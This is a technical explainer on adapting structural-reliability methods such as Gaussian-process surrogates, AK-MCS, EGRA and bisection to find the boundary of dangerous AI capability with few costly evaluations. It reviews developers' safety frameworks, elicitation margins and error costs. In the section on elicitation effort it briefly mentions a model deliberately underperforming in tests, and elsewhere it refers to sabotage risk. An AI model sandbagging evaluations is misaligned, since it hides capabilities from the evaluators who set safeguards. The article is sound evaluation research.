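# Locating the boundary of dangerous AI capability with few costly evaluations

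## Dangerous-capability boundaries and failure surfaces

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can carry out a task that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, or can help a person do so. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. The outcome depends partly on the prompt, tools and computing time the model is given. A model that fails every attempt at a task with a short prompt, no tools and a few minutes of computing time may complete it in one attempt out of three with a code interpreter, a file for notes and a hundred times the computation. Evaluators have the resources to test only a few such setups, and somebody who wants to misuse the model may well find one that they did not test.

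Structural engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An offshore platform stands under some combinations of wind, waves and steel strength and fails under others, and checking one combination can take a computationally demanding simulation. Engineers therefore check a small number of combinations, fit a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results, and use it to find where failure begins. The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested combination. Whether AI evaluators can use the same method depends on how closely their problem matches this one.

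### Terms

A configuration, written x, is one complete test setting: the model, its elicitation, its scaffold and its compute budget. Elicitation is what evaluators do to bring out a model's capabilities, such as rewriting prompts, supplying tools, or fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples). The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The compute budget limits how much computation the model may use on a run, often counted in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

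Two runs at the same configuration can end differently, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The quantity of interest is therefore the success probability p(x), the chance that one run at configuration x completes the hazardous task. Evaluators also have to choose a threshold p*, the success probability at which they will treat the capability as present, and there is no natural value for it. A threshold of 50% would treat the capability as absent in a model that succeeds one time in twenty, but a person who can make twenty independent attempts with that model and recognize a success would get at least one about 64% of the time.

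Engineers describe a structure by a limit-state function g(x). Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, follow the usual convention: g(x) is positive when the structure is safe, and zero or negative when it has failed. For AI evaluation the corresponding function is

g(x) = p* − p(x).

The capability boundary separates configurations with success rates below p* from those at or above it. If p* is 20%, a configuration that succeeds in 5% of runs has g = 0.15 and lies on the safe side, while one that succeeds in 35% of runs has g = −0.15 and lies on the failure side, an awkward name because the model has succeeded.

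As an engineering example, suppose a steel beam sticks out two metres from a wall, with a load of F₁ kilonewtons at its free end and F₂ kilonewtons halfway along. The bending moment at the wall, which measures how strongly the loads bend the beam there, is 2F₁ + F₂ kilonewton-metres. If the beam bends permanently once the moment reaches 20, then g = 20 − 2F₁ − F₂. Two loads of 5 give g = 5, and the beam holds. Raising the end load to 8 lowers g to −1, and the beam bends permanently. The failure surface is the line 2F₁ + F₂ = 20. An engineer without the formula would have to find that line by testing pairs of loads.

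| Engineering term | In the beam | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input point x | A pair of loads | A configuration |
| Limit-state function g(x) | 20 − 2F₁ − F₂ | p* − p(x) |
| Failure surface | The line 2F₁ + F₂ = 20 | The capability boundary |
| One evaluation | One simulation or load test | A batch of runs at one configuration |
| Input distribution | How often each pair of loads occurs | How often each configuration occurs in use |
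| Failure probability | Share of load pairs that break the beam | Share of configurations at or above p* |

The match is imperfect. The same load always produces the same result in an idealized beam, whereas evaluators have to estimate p(x) from runs that each succeed or fail. Loads also vary continuously, as token budgets nearly do, but scaffolds are discrete, so a map of the capability boundary may need a separate curve for each scaffold.

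### Where the boundary lies, and how much lies beyond it

Engineers usually want a failure probability as their final answer. They describe the inputs by a probability density f(x) and integrate it over the failure side:

P_f = ∫ f(x) dx, over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

Suppose both loads on the beam vary independently and normally around 5 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 1. The moment at the wall then averages 15 with a standard deviation of about 2.24, and it reaches 20 with a probability of about 1.3%. If the beam is moved to a site where the end load averages 4, the failure probability falls to about 0.09%, but the failure surface does not change.

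So an engineer can locate the boundary without knowing f(x), but needs f(x) to compute the failure probability. Moustapha and colleagues note in their survey that characterizing the failure side takes only the sign of g. In practice engineers tend to answer both questions in one computation, because the surveyed methods choose new tests to improve the estimate of P_f. The estimated boundary can then stay badly wrong in regions that realistic loads almost never reach, with little effect on the estimate of P_f.

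AI evaluators should be wary of adopting this habit, since f(x) is the part they are least likely to have. Where snow lands on a roof doesn't depend on the roof's weak points, but a person who wants to misuse a model will try one scaffold after another and keep whichever works. A configuration that is very rare among ordinary customers may therefore be the one that matters. An evaluator could still report what share of the configurations in customer traffic lies past the boundary, but that figure would describe ordinary use. For a determined attacker, it is more useful to know which configuration needs the fewest resources for p(x) to reach p*, and an evaluator can find that from the boundary without f(x).

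Success probability and failure probability are also easy to confuse. A success probability of 5% means that one run in twenty succeeds at a given configuration, while a failure probability of 5% means that one configuration in twenty, weighted by f(x), lies on the failure side.

### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

Developers publish safety frameworks, company policies that describe capability thresholds in words and tie them to safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if the help it gives novices, beyond what tools available in 2021 offer, enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A model can reach Critical capability in cybersecurity by using tools, without human intervention, to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them. OpenAI requires safeguards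 before deploying a High model and during development of a Critical one.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026. The next month, OpenAI still applied the framework's Critical cyber threshold, placing a model at that level for the first time. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) bases the rating on Astra's ability, "with the right tools and access", to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. The rating therefore describes a region of configurations, and the quoted phrase does not specify how far that region extends.

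Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop novel weapons of these kinds. In both cases the user is part of the task, so the same configuration has a different p(x) for an undergraduate than for a professional team.

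Anthropic's threshold for automated research fits the scheme of configurations less well. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities advancing at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. That is not a property of any single test setting. In an amended prospectus filed on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined it met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with Anthropic's document on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which the company judged that the model itself had not met the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, but the company-wide one is based on extrapolation.

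None of these definitions contains a p*. Phrases such as "significantly help" leave evaluators to decide how often a model must succeed, and a different choice would move the boundary. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this vagueness throughout the industry when they scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and cover written commitments, which may differ from what a company does.

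### How hard evaluators must try, and what margin they leave

OpenAI requires its evaluators to elicit capabilities using the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If the company plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, evaluators should also consider fine-tuning, because outsiders could then fine-tune the model too. OpenAI still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on capability. This is correct because the highest success probability among the tested configurations can't exceed the highest among all configurations, so further searching can raise the figure but never lower it. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, but it sets no numerical margin. For a model that might deliberately underperform in tests, it allows a conservative upper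 bound on the results.

Anthropic's early policy called for evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by gains in efficiency. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with general requirements to match the effort expected of adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. It explained that specific methods went out of date and that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right buffer.

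In the update log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) also records gaps in its own testing. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers draw several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason in writing first. In one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

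Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, still allowed lighter safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4 doesn't set a required amount of elicitation or a buffer. It calls for strong arguments about risk, and Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The rewrite also changed much more than the testing rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

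Google DeepMind builds its margin into the test score. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, calls the thresholds Critical Capability Levels and relies on early-warning evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) addresses missed capability most directly. Developers can sign it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to leaving a safety margin for under-elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. The code does not set a numerical value for the margin.

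A margin in score can be converted into a margin in compute only if the steepness of p(x) is known. Suppose p(x) rises by five percentage points with each doubling of effective compute. An alert set ten points below p* then gives two doublings of notice, which is a fourfold buffer. A sixfold buffer would need an alert about thirteen points below p*. But if p(x) jumps from 2% to 60% within a single doubling, the ten-point alert gives no useful notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models. If such jumps occur, a record of smooth progress is weak support for any fixed margin.

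### What an evaluation costs

In biology, a single comparison can require a large laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of constructing a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

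So a trial with 153 people, each of whom needed bench space, materials and supervision, could not distinguish a modest hindrance from a large benefit. It tested only one kind of user, with models from one period. In the month the results appeared, Anthropic was already publishing a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than any in the trial. Repeating this experiment at fifty configurations to map a boundary would be impractical.

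Agent runs, in which a model works through a long task by itself, need no laboratory, but they are expensive because they must be repeated many times. If a model fails twenty runs out of twenty, its true success probability could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success probability of 5% or more takes 59 straight failures. Getting that much assurance for every combination of four elicitation methods, five scaffolds and six compute budgets would take 7,080 runs, or about six and a half years of running time if each run lasts eight hours. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill, and somebody still has to check whether a run failed because the model lacked the ability or because a tool broke.

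Developers already ration their evaluation effort. Before it revised its policy in 2024, Anthropic evaluated models every three months and found that this pace pushed teams towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model and reserves "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, for cases that need more evidence. The automated tests are proxies, with preset score levels that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. Engineers similarly combine quick predictions from a surrogate model with slower, more thorough checks, but their surrogate also estimates its likely error at each untested point, and they use that estimate to choose the next check.

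### False safety and false alarms

False safety means classifying a configuration as below the danger threshold when it is actually at or above the threshold, and a false alarm is the reverse. Ordinary accuracy counts the two errors equally, which would be a mistake here. OpenAI tracks only capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Stelling and colleagues add that irreversible harm leaves little chance to learn from accidents, as aviation and nuclear power did to improve their safety practices.

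The imbalance changes how much evidence a developer should wait for. Let q be the probability, given the tests so far, that a configuration is at or above the threshold. If false safety costs C_s and a false alarm costs C_a, treating the configuration as dangerous has the lower expected cost whenever

q > C_a / (C_a + C_s).

If false safety is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once q exceeds 1%. A surrogate that classifies most configurations correctly could therefore still lead to poor decisions if its mistakes are mainly on the failure side of the boundary.

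Developers have sometimes acted without first establishing that a model had crossed a capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It concluded 25 days later that the model had it. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research-automation threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

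False alarms still have downsides. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a developer that holds back a cyber model also withholds it from people who defend networks. Wrongly judging a model safe is not always the worse error, because a developer that finds the mistake while the model is still on its own servers can restrict access or add safeguards, though that won't undo harm already done. Once it has published the weights, it can't recall them.

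## How a surrogate model searches for a failure surface

Testing configurations on a regular grid is wasteful because most of the tests land far from the boundary, where the model clearly succeeds or fails. Engineers need fewer tests when they choose each one based on the results so far, which they call active learning.

### The active-learning loop

Moustapha and colleagues fit most of the methods they surveyed into one loop:

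1. Test a small set of points spread across the input ranges (the initial design).
2. Fit the surrogate to every result so far.
3. Predict g at a large number of untested candidate points, and estimate the failure probability from those predictions.
4. Check a stopping rule.
5. If the rule doesn't yet allow stopping, score the candidates with a learning function, run the real test at the best one, and return to step 2.

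Engineers often use Latin hypercube sampling to choose the initial tests. With ten tests, this method divides the range of each input into ten bands and places exactly one test in each band. An evaluator who varies the token budget and the number of fine-tuning examples would try ten values of each, whereas a three-by-three grid tries only three. *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) repeats a rule of thumb of ten initial tests per input but describes the right number as a largely open question.

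The real test in step 5 is usually the only slow part. *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, 2005) used a loop of this kind to find which values of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Picking a test from 2,000 candidates took 20 seconds, and running the simulation took about three minutes. When an AI evaluation takes hours to run, even a slow method of picking tests would add little to the total time.

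### From response surfaces to EGRA and AK-MCS

Before active learning, engineers commonly replaced an expensive calculation with a polynomial, called a response surface. Moustapha and colleagues trace the approach to Faravelli's use of a quadratic polynomial in 1989. A year later, Bucher and Bourgund used one quadratic surface to locate the most probable failure point, the likeliest combination of inputs at which the structure fails, and then fitted a second surface near that point. A quadratic in two inputs has only six coefficients, so fitting it takes few tests. But Bect and colleagues point out that its accuracy depends on how closely the true function resembles the chosen shape, and extra tests don't correct a wrong shape. A parabola, for example, is a poor fit for a success probability that stays near zero, climbs and then levels off.

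Other methods searched directly for the most probable failure point and drew a straight or parabolic boundary through it. According to the theory manual for Dakota (2021), an engineering software package, the search can stall on a function that isn't smooth, it finds at most one failure point at a time, and the simple boundary can poorly match the true boundary when that is strongly curved. Bichon and colleagues published efficient global reliability analysis (EGRA) in 2008 to handle these cases. It uses a Gaussian process to search for many points along the boundary.

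Huang, El Hami and Radi (2016) describe the EGRA algorithm in *Overview of Structural Reliability Analysis Methods*. For n inputs, it starts with (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 tests, which is six for two inputs and fifteen for four. It then searches the whole input space for the point with the highest "expected feasibility", a score explained below, and tests there, repeating this until no point scores above 0.001. The engineer uses the surrogate to compute a failure probability only after the search ends.

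*AK-MCS* (Echard, Gayton and Lemaire, 2011) combines the Gaussian process, also known as Kriging, with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by drawing random inputs and counting failures. The method draws a large population of points from the input distribution, perhaps a million, and runs the real test on a few of them. The surrogate predicts the sign of g for the rest. The share with a predicted value of zero or below is the estimated failure probability, which the method updates in every round. Each new test point also comes from the population, so the engineer doesn't need a separate optimization program to search the space between its points.

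AI evaluators can use the AK-MCS search even without an input distribution. Instead of sampling a random population, they can list every configuration they could test, such as the 120 combinations of elicitation method, scaffold and compute budget in the earlier cost example. The AK-MCS learning function can rank these configurations without data on how often each occurs.

### What the Gaussian process predicts

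A Gaussian process treats g as an unknown function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. An engineer specifies it with a mean and a kernel. The mean, β, is the value of g expected before any tests, and is often the same everywhere. The kernel, k(x, x′), is the covariance between g(x) and g(x′). It usually falls with distance, so a test provides information about nearby points but almost none about distant ones.

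After n exact tests, the prediction at an untested point x is a normal distribution with mean m(x) and variance s²(x). In slightly different letters from those of Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C2*, the formulas are

m(x) = β + c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − β1)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ c(x).

- y is the column of n results and 1 is a column of n ones, so y − β1 lists how far each result lies from the mean.
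- c(x) is the column of covariances between x and each tested point, and ᵀ turns it into a row.
- K is the n-by-n table of covariances among the tested points. Multiplying by its inverse, K⁻¹, prevents two tests side by side from counting as two independent pieces of evidence.
- k(x, x) is the variance at x before any tests, and the term after it is the reduction that the tests have brought.

At a tested point, the prediction m(x) equals the result and the uncertainty s(x) is zero. Far from all the tests, c(x) is almost zero, so the prediction returns to β with its original uncertainty. The variance formula doesn't contain the test results y, so an evaluator can calculate before running a test how much it would reduce the uncertainty. For the same reason, a surprising result doesn't widen the error estimates nearby unless the evaluator also revises the kernel.

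Engineers normally use maximum likelihood to revise the overall variance, the distance over which covariance fades, and β. They choose the values that would have made the observed results most probable. Jaber and colleagues warn that s(x) depends on these estimates and on the Gaussian assumption, and that it guarantees nothing about the true error.

AI evaluators could run into this problem at the start. If the model fails every run at the first ten configurations, the ten estimates of g all equal p*, and maximum likelihood sets β to p* and the overall variance to zero. The surrogate then gives s(x) = 0 everywhere and classes every configuration as safe with complete confidence, although its data include no successes. To avoid this, evaluators could fix the variance from experience with earlier models, or continue the initial design until at least one configuration produces successes.

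The formulas also assume that each test measures g exactly. If a configuration has a 20% success probability, an estimate from twenty runs has a standard error of about nine percentage points. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) handles such noise by adding its variance to the diagonal of K. The surrogate then no longer passes exactly through the results, and some uncertainty remains even at tested configurations.

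### A worked example with two tests

In an example with a single input, x might be compute on a logarithmic scale, and g is in arbitrary units. β is 0 and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points, so the variance before testing is 1 everywhere. A test at x = 0 gives g = +1 (safe), and a test at x = 2 gives g = −1 (failure).

The covariance between the tested points is exp(−2) = 0.1353. Working out K⁻¹y gives the weights 1.1565 and −1.1565, so the predicted mean is

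m(x) = 1.1565 × [exp(−x²/2) − exp(−(x − 2)²/2)].

At x = 1, halfway between the tests, the two terms cancel, so the mean is 0. Both entries of c(x) are 0.6065 and both entries of K⁻¹c(x) are 0.5342, so the variance is 1 − 2 × 0.6065 × 0.5342 = 0.352 and the standard deviation is 0.593. At x = 0.5, the mean is 1.1565 × (0.8825 − 0.3247) = 0.645, and the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.422.

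The learning function in AK-MCS divides the distance from the threshold by the uncertainty:

U(x) = |m(x)| / s(x).

When U is low, the predicted sign of g could easily be wrong. Under the surrogate's assumptions, the chance of this is Φ(−U), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At x = 0.5, U is 1.53 and the chance is about 6%. At x = 1, U is 0 and the chance is 50%, so the next test is at x = 1.

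Suppose the test at x = 1 gives g = +0.4. The predicted boundary then moves to about x = 1.26, where U is now 0, so the next test goes there. At x = 1.5, the standard deviation has dropped from 0.422 to 0.134 and U has risen from 1.53 to 2.8. The standard deviation would have dropped by the same amount for any result at x = 1.

### Three learning functions compared

The expected feasibility used in EGRA is an average over the values that g might take at a point:

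EF(x) = E[max(0, ε − |g(x)|)], with ε = 2s(x).

A value exactly on the threshold contributes ε to the average, a value further away contributes less, and one more than ε away contributes nothing. Bect and colleagues show that this average equals s(x) multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the chance of misclassification. So if two points have the same U, the one with twice the standard deviation has twice the expected feasibility.

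Bryan and colleagues proposed a simpler score, which they named the straddle heuristic. For a threshold t it is

straddle(x) = 1.96 s(x) − |m(x) − t|.

The score is highest for points whose predicted values are both close to the threshold and uncertain. It turns negative when the threshold lies outside the 95% interval around the prediction. For t = 0, this happens when U exceeds 1.96.

In the two-test example, the rules agree that x = 1 is a better choice than x = 0.5. They part ways if the candidates also include x = 4, far from both tests:

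| x | Mean | Standard deviation | U (lowest wins) | Expected feasibility (highest wins) | Straddle (highest wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.645 | 0.422 | 1.53 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.593 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| 4 | −0.156 | 0.991 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.79 |

U still selects x = 1, where the predicted boundary lies, while expected feasibility and straddle both select x = 4, where the surrogate has hardly any information. Whether x = 4 is worth testing depends on what it represents. If it is a compute budget that an attacker could afford, the test is useful because a second dangerous region might lie there. If nobody could run the model at that scale, the test is wasted. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that straddle tends to test the edges of the input range too often.

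The prior mean also affects the choice. The point x = 4 looks close to the boundary partly because β is 0, which equals the threshold. With β = 1, regions far from any test would have a U of about 1 and a misclassification chance of about 16%, and a search by U would test them later. An evaluator whose early results are mostly safe will estimate a positive β and so tend to put off exploring unfamiliar configurations.

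Bryan and colleagues found that when a search scores points only by their chance of misclassification, it keeps choosing points close to the first boundary point it reaches. On a wavy two-dimensional function, an equivalent rule had not reached 99% accuracy after 10,000 tests, while straddle reached it after about 106. AK-MCS works well on many problems even though minimizing U is mathematically the same rule. A likely reason is that AK-MCS chooses from a fixed population of points and its test results are exact. Once it has tested a point, s(x) there is zero, so the search can't return to it.

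That protection disappears when results are noisy. Ishibashi and colleagues describe how a search can then keep testing one candidate and ignore the others, because the candidate's true value is so near the threshold that its class stays in doubt. If the threshold is 20%, an AI evaluator who follows U could spend the whole remaining budget on a configuration with a success probability of 19.9%, although its classification hardly matters.

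An evaluator can also apply these rules to p(x) without first converting it to g. *Principle of AK methods*, a software guide, defines U for any threshold T as the distance between the prediction and T, divided by the standard deviation. If policymakers later change p*, the evaluator can reuse all the earlier results, but may need more tests near the new boundary because the earlier ones will have clustered around the old one.

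### When the search stops

AK-MCS stops adding tests once U is at least 2 at every point in the population. The chance of misclassifying any single point is then at most Φ(−2), or 2.28%. This is about half the 5% often associated with two standard deviations, because the 5% counts errors in both directions and only an error past zero changes the sign of g.

The limit applies to the point with the lowest U. If all of 10,000 points had a U of exactly 2, about 228 would be on the wrong side, but most points have a much higher U, so the expected number of mistakes is far lower. Moustapha and colleagues call the rule extremely conservative because it leads engineers to run tests they don't need. Some later methods use an average over the population instead, or stop while a small proportion of points still has U below 2.

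The rule may not be strict enough on the safe side for an AI evaluator. A developer who considers false safety 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act on a 1% chance of danger, and so can class a configuration as safe only if its predicted g is at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero. The same developer can stop much earlier on the failure side, because a configuration that is probably dangerous will get the same safeguards as one that certainly is. An average over all the candidates would be a poor substitute for the rule, since a few doubtful configurations could go unnoticed among many that are clearly safe.

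After the search, AK-MCS checks whether its population was large enough. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, usually has to be below 5%. This takes about 40,000 points for a failure probability of 1% and about 400,000 for 0.1%. If the population is too small, the method enlarges it and resumes the search. This requires few real tests because the surrogate supplies nearly all the values. For very rare failures, though, engineers often replace plain Monte Carlo with subset simulation.

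Other rules stop the search once the estimated failure probability has changed little over several rounds. Moustapha and colleagues warn that these rules can end the search too early if the initial surrogate is very inaccurate. An AI evaluator who has not yet seen a success might estimate round after round that no configurations lie beyond the boundary, and mistake the stable estimate for an accurate one.

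Ishibashi and colleagues offer a rule that avoids endless retesting near the threshold. The evaluator chooses a margin of width ε centred on the threshold. With p* at 20% and ε at ten percentage points, the evaluator may class configurations between 15% and 25% as too close to call. For each candidate, the surrogate gives the probabilities that g is above the threshold, below it, and outside the margin. The smallest of the three is the candidate's score, and the evaluator next tests the candidate with the highest score. A point that is very likely inside the margin, according to the surrogate, gets a low score, so the search tests other points instead.

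The sum of the scores also bounds the chance that at least one candidate is in the wrong class. If the sum is 0.05 or less, there is at least a 95% chance that every candidate is in the right class. This standard is demanding, because with 1,000 candidates the average score has to fall to 0.00005. The bound also holds only if the Gaussian process correctly describes the function, which evaluators can't verify with a handful of tests.

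Jaber and colleagues try to reduce that dependence with conformal prediction, a way of building error intervals from a model's actual mistakes. They leave out each test in turn, measure how badly the surrogate predicts it from the others, and widen or narrow the intervals accordingly. The resulting guarantee holds without the Gaussian assumption, but only if the tests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Tests that a learning function picked in response to earlier results aren't obviously exchangeable.

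### Stepwise uncertainty reduction

U, expected feasibility and straddle score a point only by the prediction at that point. They take no account of what its result would reveal about the rest of the space. Bect and colleagues derived a family of rules, called stepwise uncertainty reduction, that score a test by its expected effect on all the candidates together. In one version the score of a test at x is

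J(x) = E[∫ τ(z) f(z) dz], after adding a test at x.

Here τ(z) is the chance of misclassifying point z, f(z) is the input distribution, and the integral is the surrogate's estimate of the total misclassified region. The expectation averages over the possible results of a test at x, and the next test goes to the x with the lowest J(x).

To score a candidate, Bect and colleagues take twelve representative results from its predicted distribution. For each result, they update the surrogate as if the test had produced it, then add up the chances of misclassification over all the points. The candidate's score is the weighted average of the twelve totals. Repeating this for every candidate is slow, so they limit the calculation to the few hundred points with the highest current chance of misclassification, and find that this loses almost no accuracy.

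In the two-test example, suppose the only points of interest are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with equal weight. Their chances of being misclassified add up to 0.63. A test at x = 1 would cut the expected total to 0.06, while a test at x = 0.5 would cut it to about 0.155. Testing the middle point reduces the total more because its classification is the least certain of the three and it has a close neighbour on each side.

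The procedure chooses each test as though it were the last. Planning the whole budget would be better in theory, but Bect and colleagues note that the calculation becomes unmanageable beyond a few steps. In their comparison on a standard engineering problem, looking one step ahead took a few evaluations fewer than U to reach a rough estimate. The saving could matter more to an AI evaluator who pays for a large batch of runs at each configuration.

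AI evaluators could replace f(z) with equal weights for all configurations, or with weights that favor those within an attacker's budget. They could also replace τ(z) with the expected loss of the better decision, which in the earlier notation is the smaller of q × C_s (for calling z safe) and (1 − q) × C_a (for calling it dangerous). The search would then concentrate on configurations where uncertainty could lead to serious mistakes.

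### Testing in batches

Choosing one test at a time is slow when each takes hours. Twenty tests of eight hours each take almost a week if run one after another, but only eight hours if run in parallel. However, the twenty candidates with the lowest U are often close neighbours, so each would give nearly the same information.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues describe several ways to spread out a batch of tests in *Parallel active learning reliability analysis*. One groups the promising candidates into clusters and tests the centre of each, though the right number of clusters is hard to know in advance. Another fits several kinds of surrogate and uses each to choose one test, which limits the batch size to the number of surrogates. A third lowers the score of every candidate near a point already in the batch, but the formula for the reduction may not match the real effect of a test.

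The Kriging believer method chooses a batch of tests one at a time. After each choice, it updates the surrogate as if the test had returned the predicted mean. In the two-test example, the search by U first selects x = 1 and assumes that g is 0 there. The means stay the same, but at x = 0.5 the standard deviation falls to 0.134 and U rises to 4.8. If the candidates are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4, the second test in the batch is at x = 4.

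Stepwise uncertainty reduction can score a whole batch at once, because the expected misclassification after several tests has the same form as after one. *Fast parallel kriging-based stepwise uncertainty reduction* introduces such criteria. Zhou and colleagues derive one that also gives the expected gain from each extra test, so the batch size can vary from round to round. Even in a well-chosen batch, no test can be chosen using the results of the others, so batching may increase the total number of tests while reducing the number of rounds. An evaluator has to decide whether money or time is scarcer.

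### Scaffolds and other unordered choices

The kernel in the worked example depends on the distance between inputs, but scaffolds have no inherent distance between them. Numbering five scaffolds from 1 to 5 and using the numbers as positions would build in the assumption that scaffold 1 is more similar to scaffold 2 than to scaffold 5, which may be false.

A common solution multiplies an ordinary kernel for the numerical inputs by a correlation between scaffolds:

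k((z, a), (z′, b)) = k₀(z, z′) × T(a, b).

z and z′ are numerical settings, such as the logarithm of the token budget, and a and b are scaffolds. T(a, b) is 1 when the scaffolds are the same. For two different scaffolds, the surrogate fits each one's curve without using the other's results if T(a, b) is 0, and fits one curve to both if it is 1. The table of correlations T must have no negative eigenvalues, because otherwise the formulas could produce a negative variance.

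Suppose the prior for g has zero mean and unit variance, as before, and an evaluator has tested only scaffold A, at one token budget, and found g = +1. If the correlation between scaffolds A and B is 0.8, the surrogate predicts a g of 0.8 for B at that budget, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and about a 9% chance of misclassification. If the correlation is 0.3, the prediction is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.95 and about a 38% chance of misclassification. Assuming a strong correlation can therefore save many tests, but if the assumption is wrong, it creates false confidence about a scaffold that nobody has tested.

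Five scaffolds have ten pairwise correlations, and twenty have 190, far too many to estimate from a few dozen tests. An evaluator could use a single correlation for all pairs, or group similar scaffolds and use one value within groups and a lower one between them. Either way, the initial design should include several scaffolds at similar budgets, because otherwise the evaluator can't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of compute. The product form also assumes that success varies equally smoothly with compute under every scaffold. If one scaffold suddenly starts to work at a certain budget while the others improve gradually, it may be better to fit that scaffold separately, even though this requires more tests.

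## What theory says about the number of evaluations needed

The number of tests needed to find a capability boundary depends mostly on what the evaluator can assume about the boundary. A few tests are enough if extra effort never lowers the probability of success and every test gives a definite answer. The number rises quickly once results depend on chance or the evaluator varies several inputs.

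### Bisection along one axis

Suppose an evaluator can fine-tune a model on 13 different amounts of data and wants to know the smallest amount at which a hazardous capability appears. There are 14 possible answers, because the capability may be absent at all 13. If the tests were always correct, the evaluator could test the seventh amount first. A positive result would leave amounts 1 to 7 as possible answers, and a negative result would leave 8 to 13 or none. Each further test would remove about half of the remaining answers.

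This method, called bisection, finds a boundary among m possible positions in about log₂(m) tests. It takes at most four tests for 14 positions, ten for 1,000 and twenty for a million. Castro and Nowak show in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* that on a continuous axis, the error after n tests is at most 2^−(n+1) of the range. Ten tests therefore locate the boundary to within 0.05% of the range.

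Bisection depends on monotonicity, which here means that more effort never reduces capability. A negative result at the seventh amount rules out the six smaller amounts only if none of them could work better. If too much fine-tuning damages the model, the capability could be present at the third to fifth amounts and gone by the seventh, and bisection would miss it because it tests only larger amounts after a negative result. Cheshire, Menard and Carpentier (2020), in *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, point out that without monotonicity an evaluator has to test every position, even when the results are certain.

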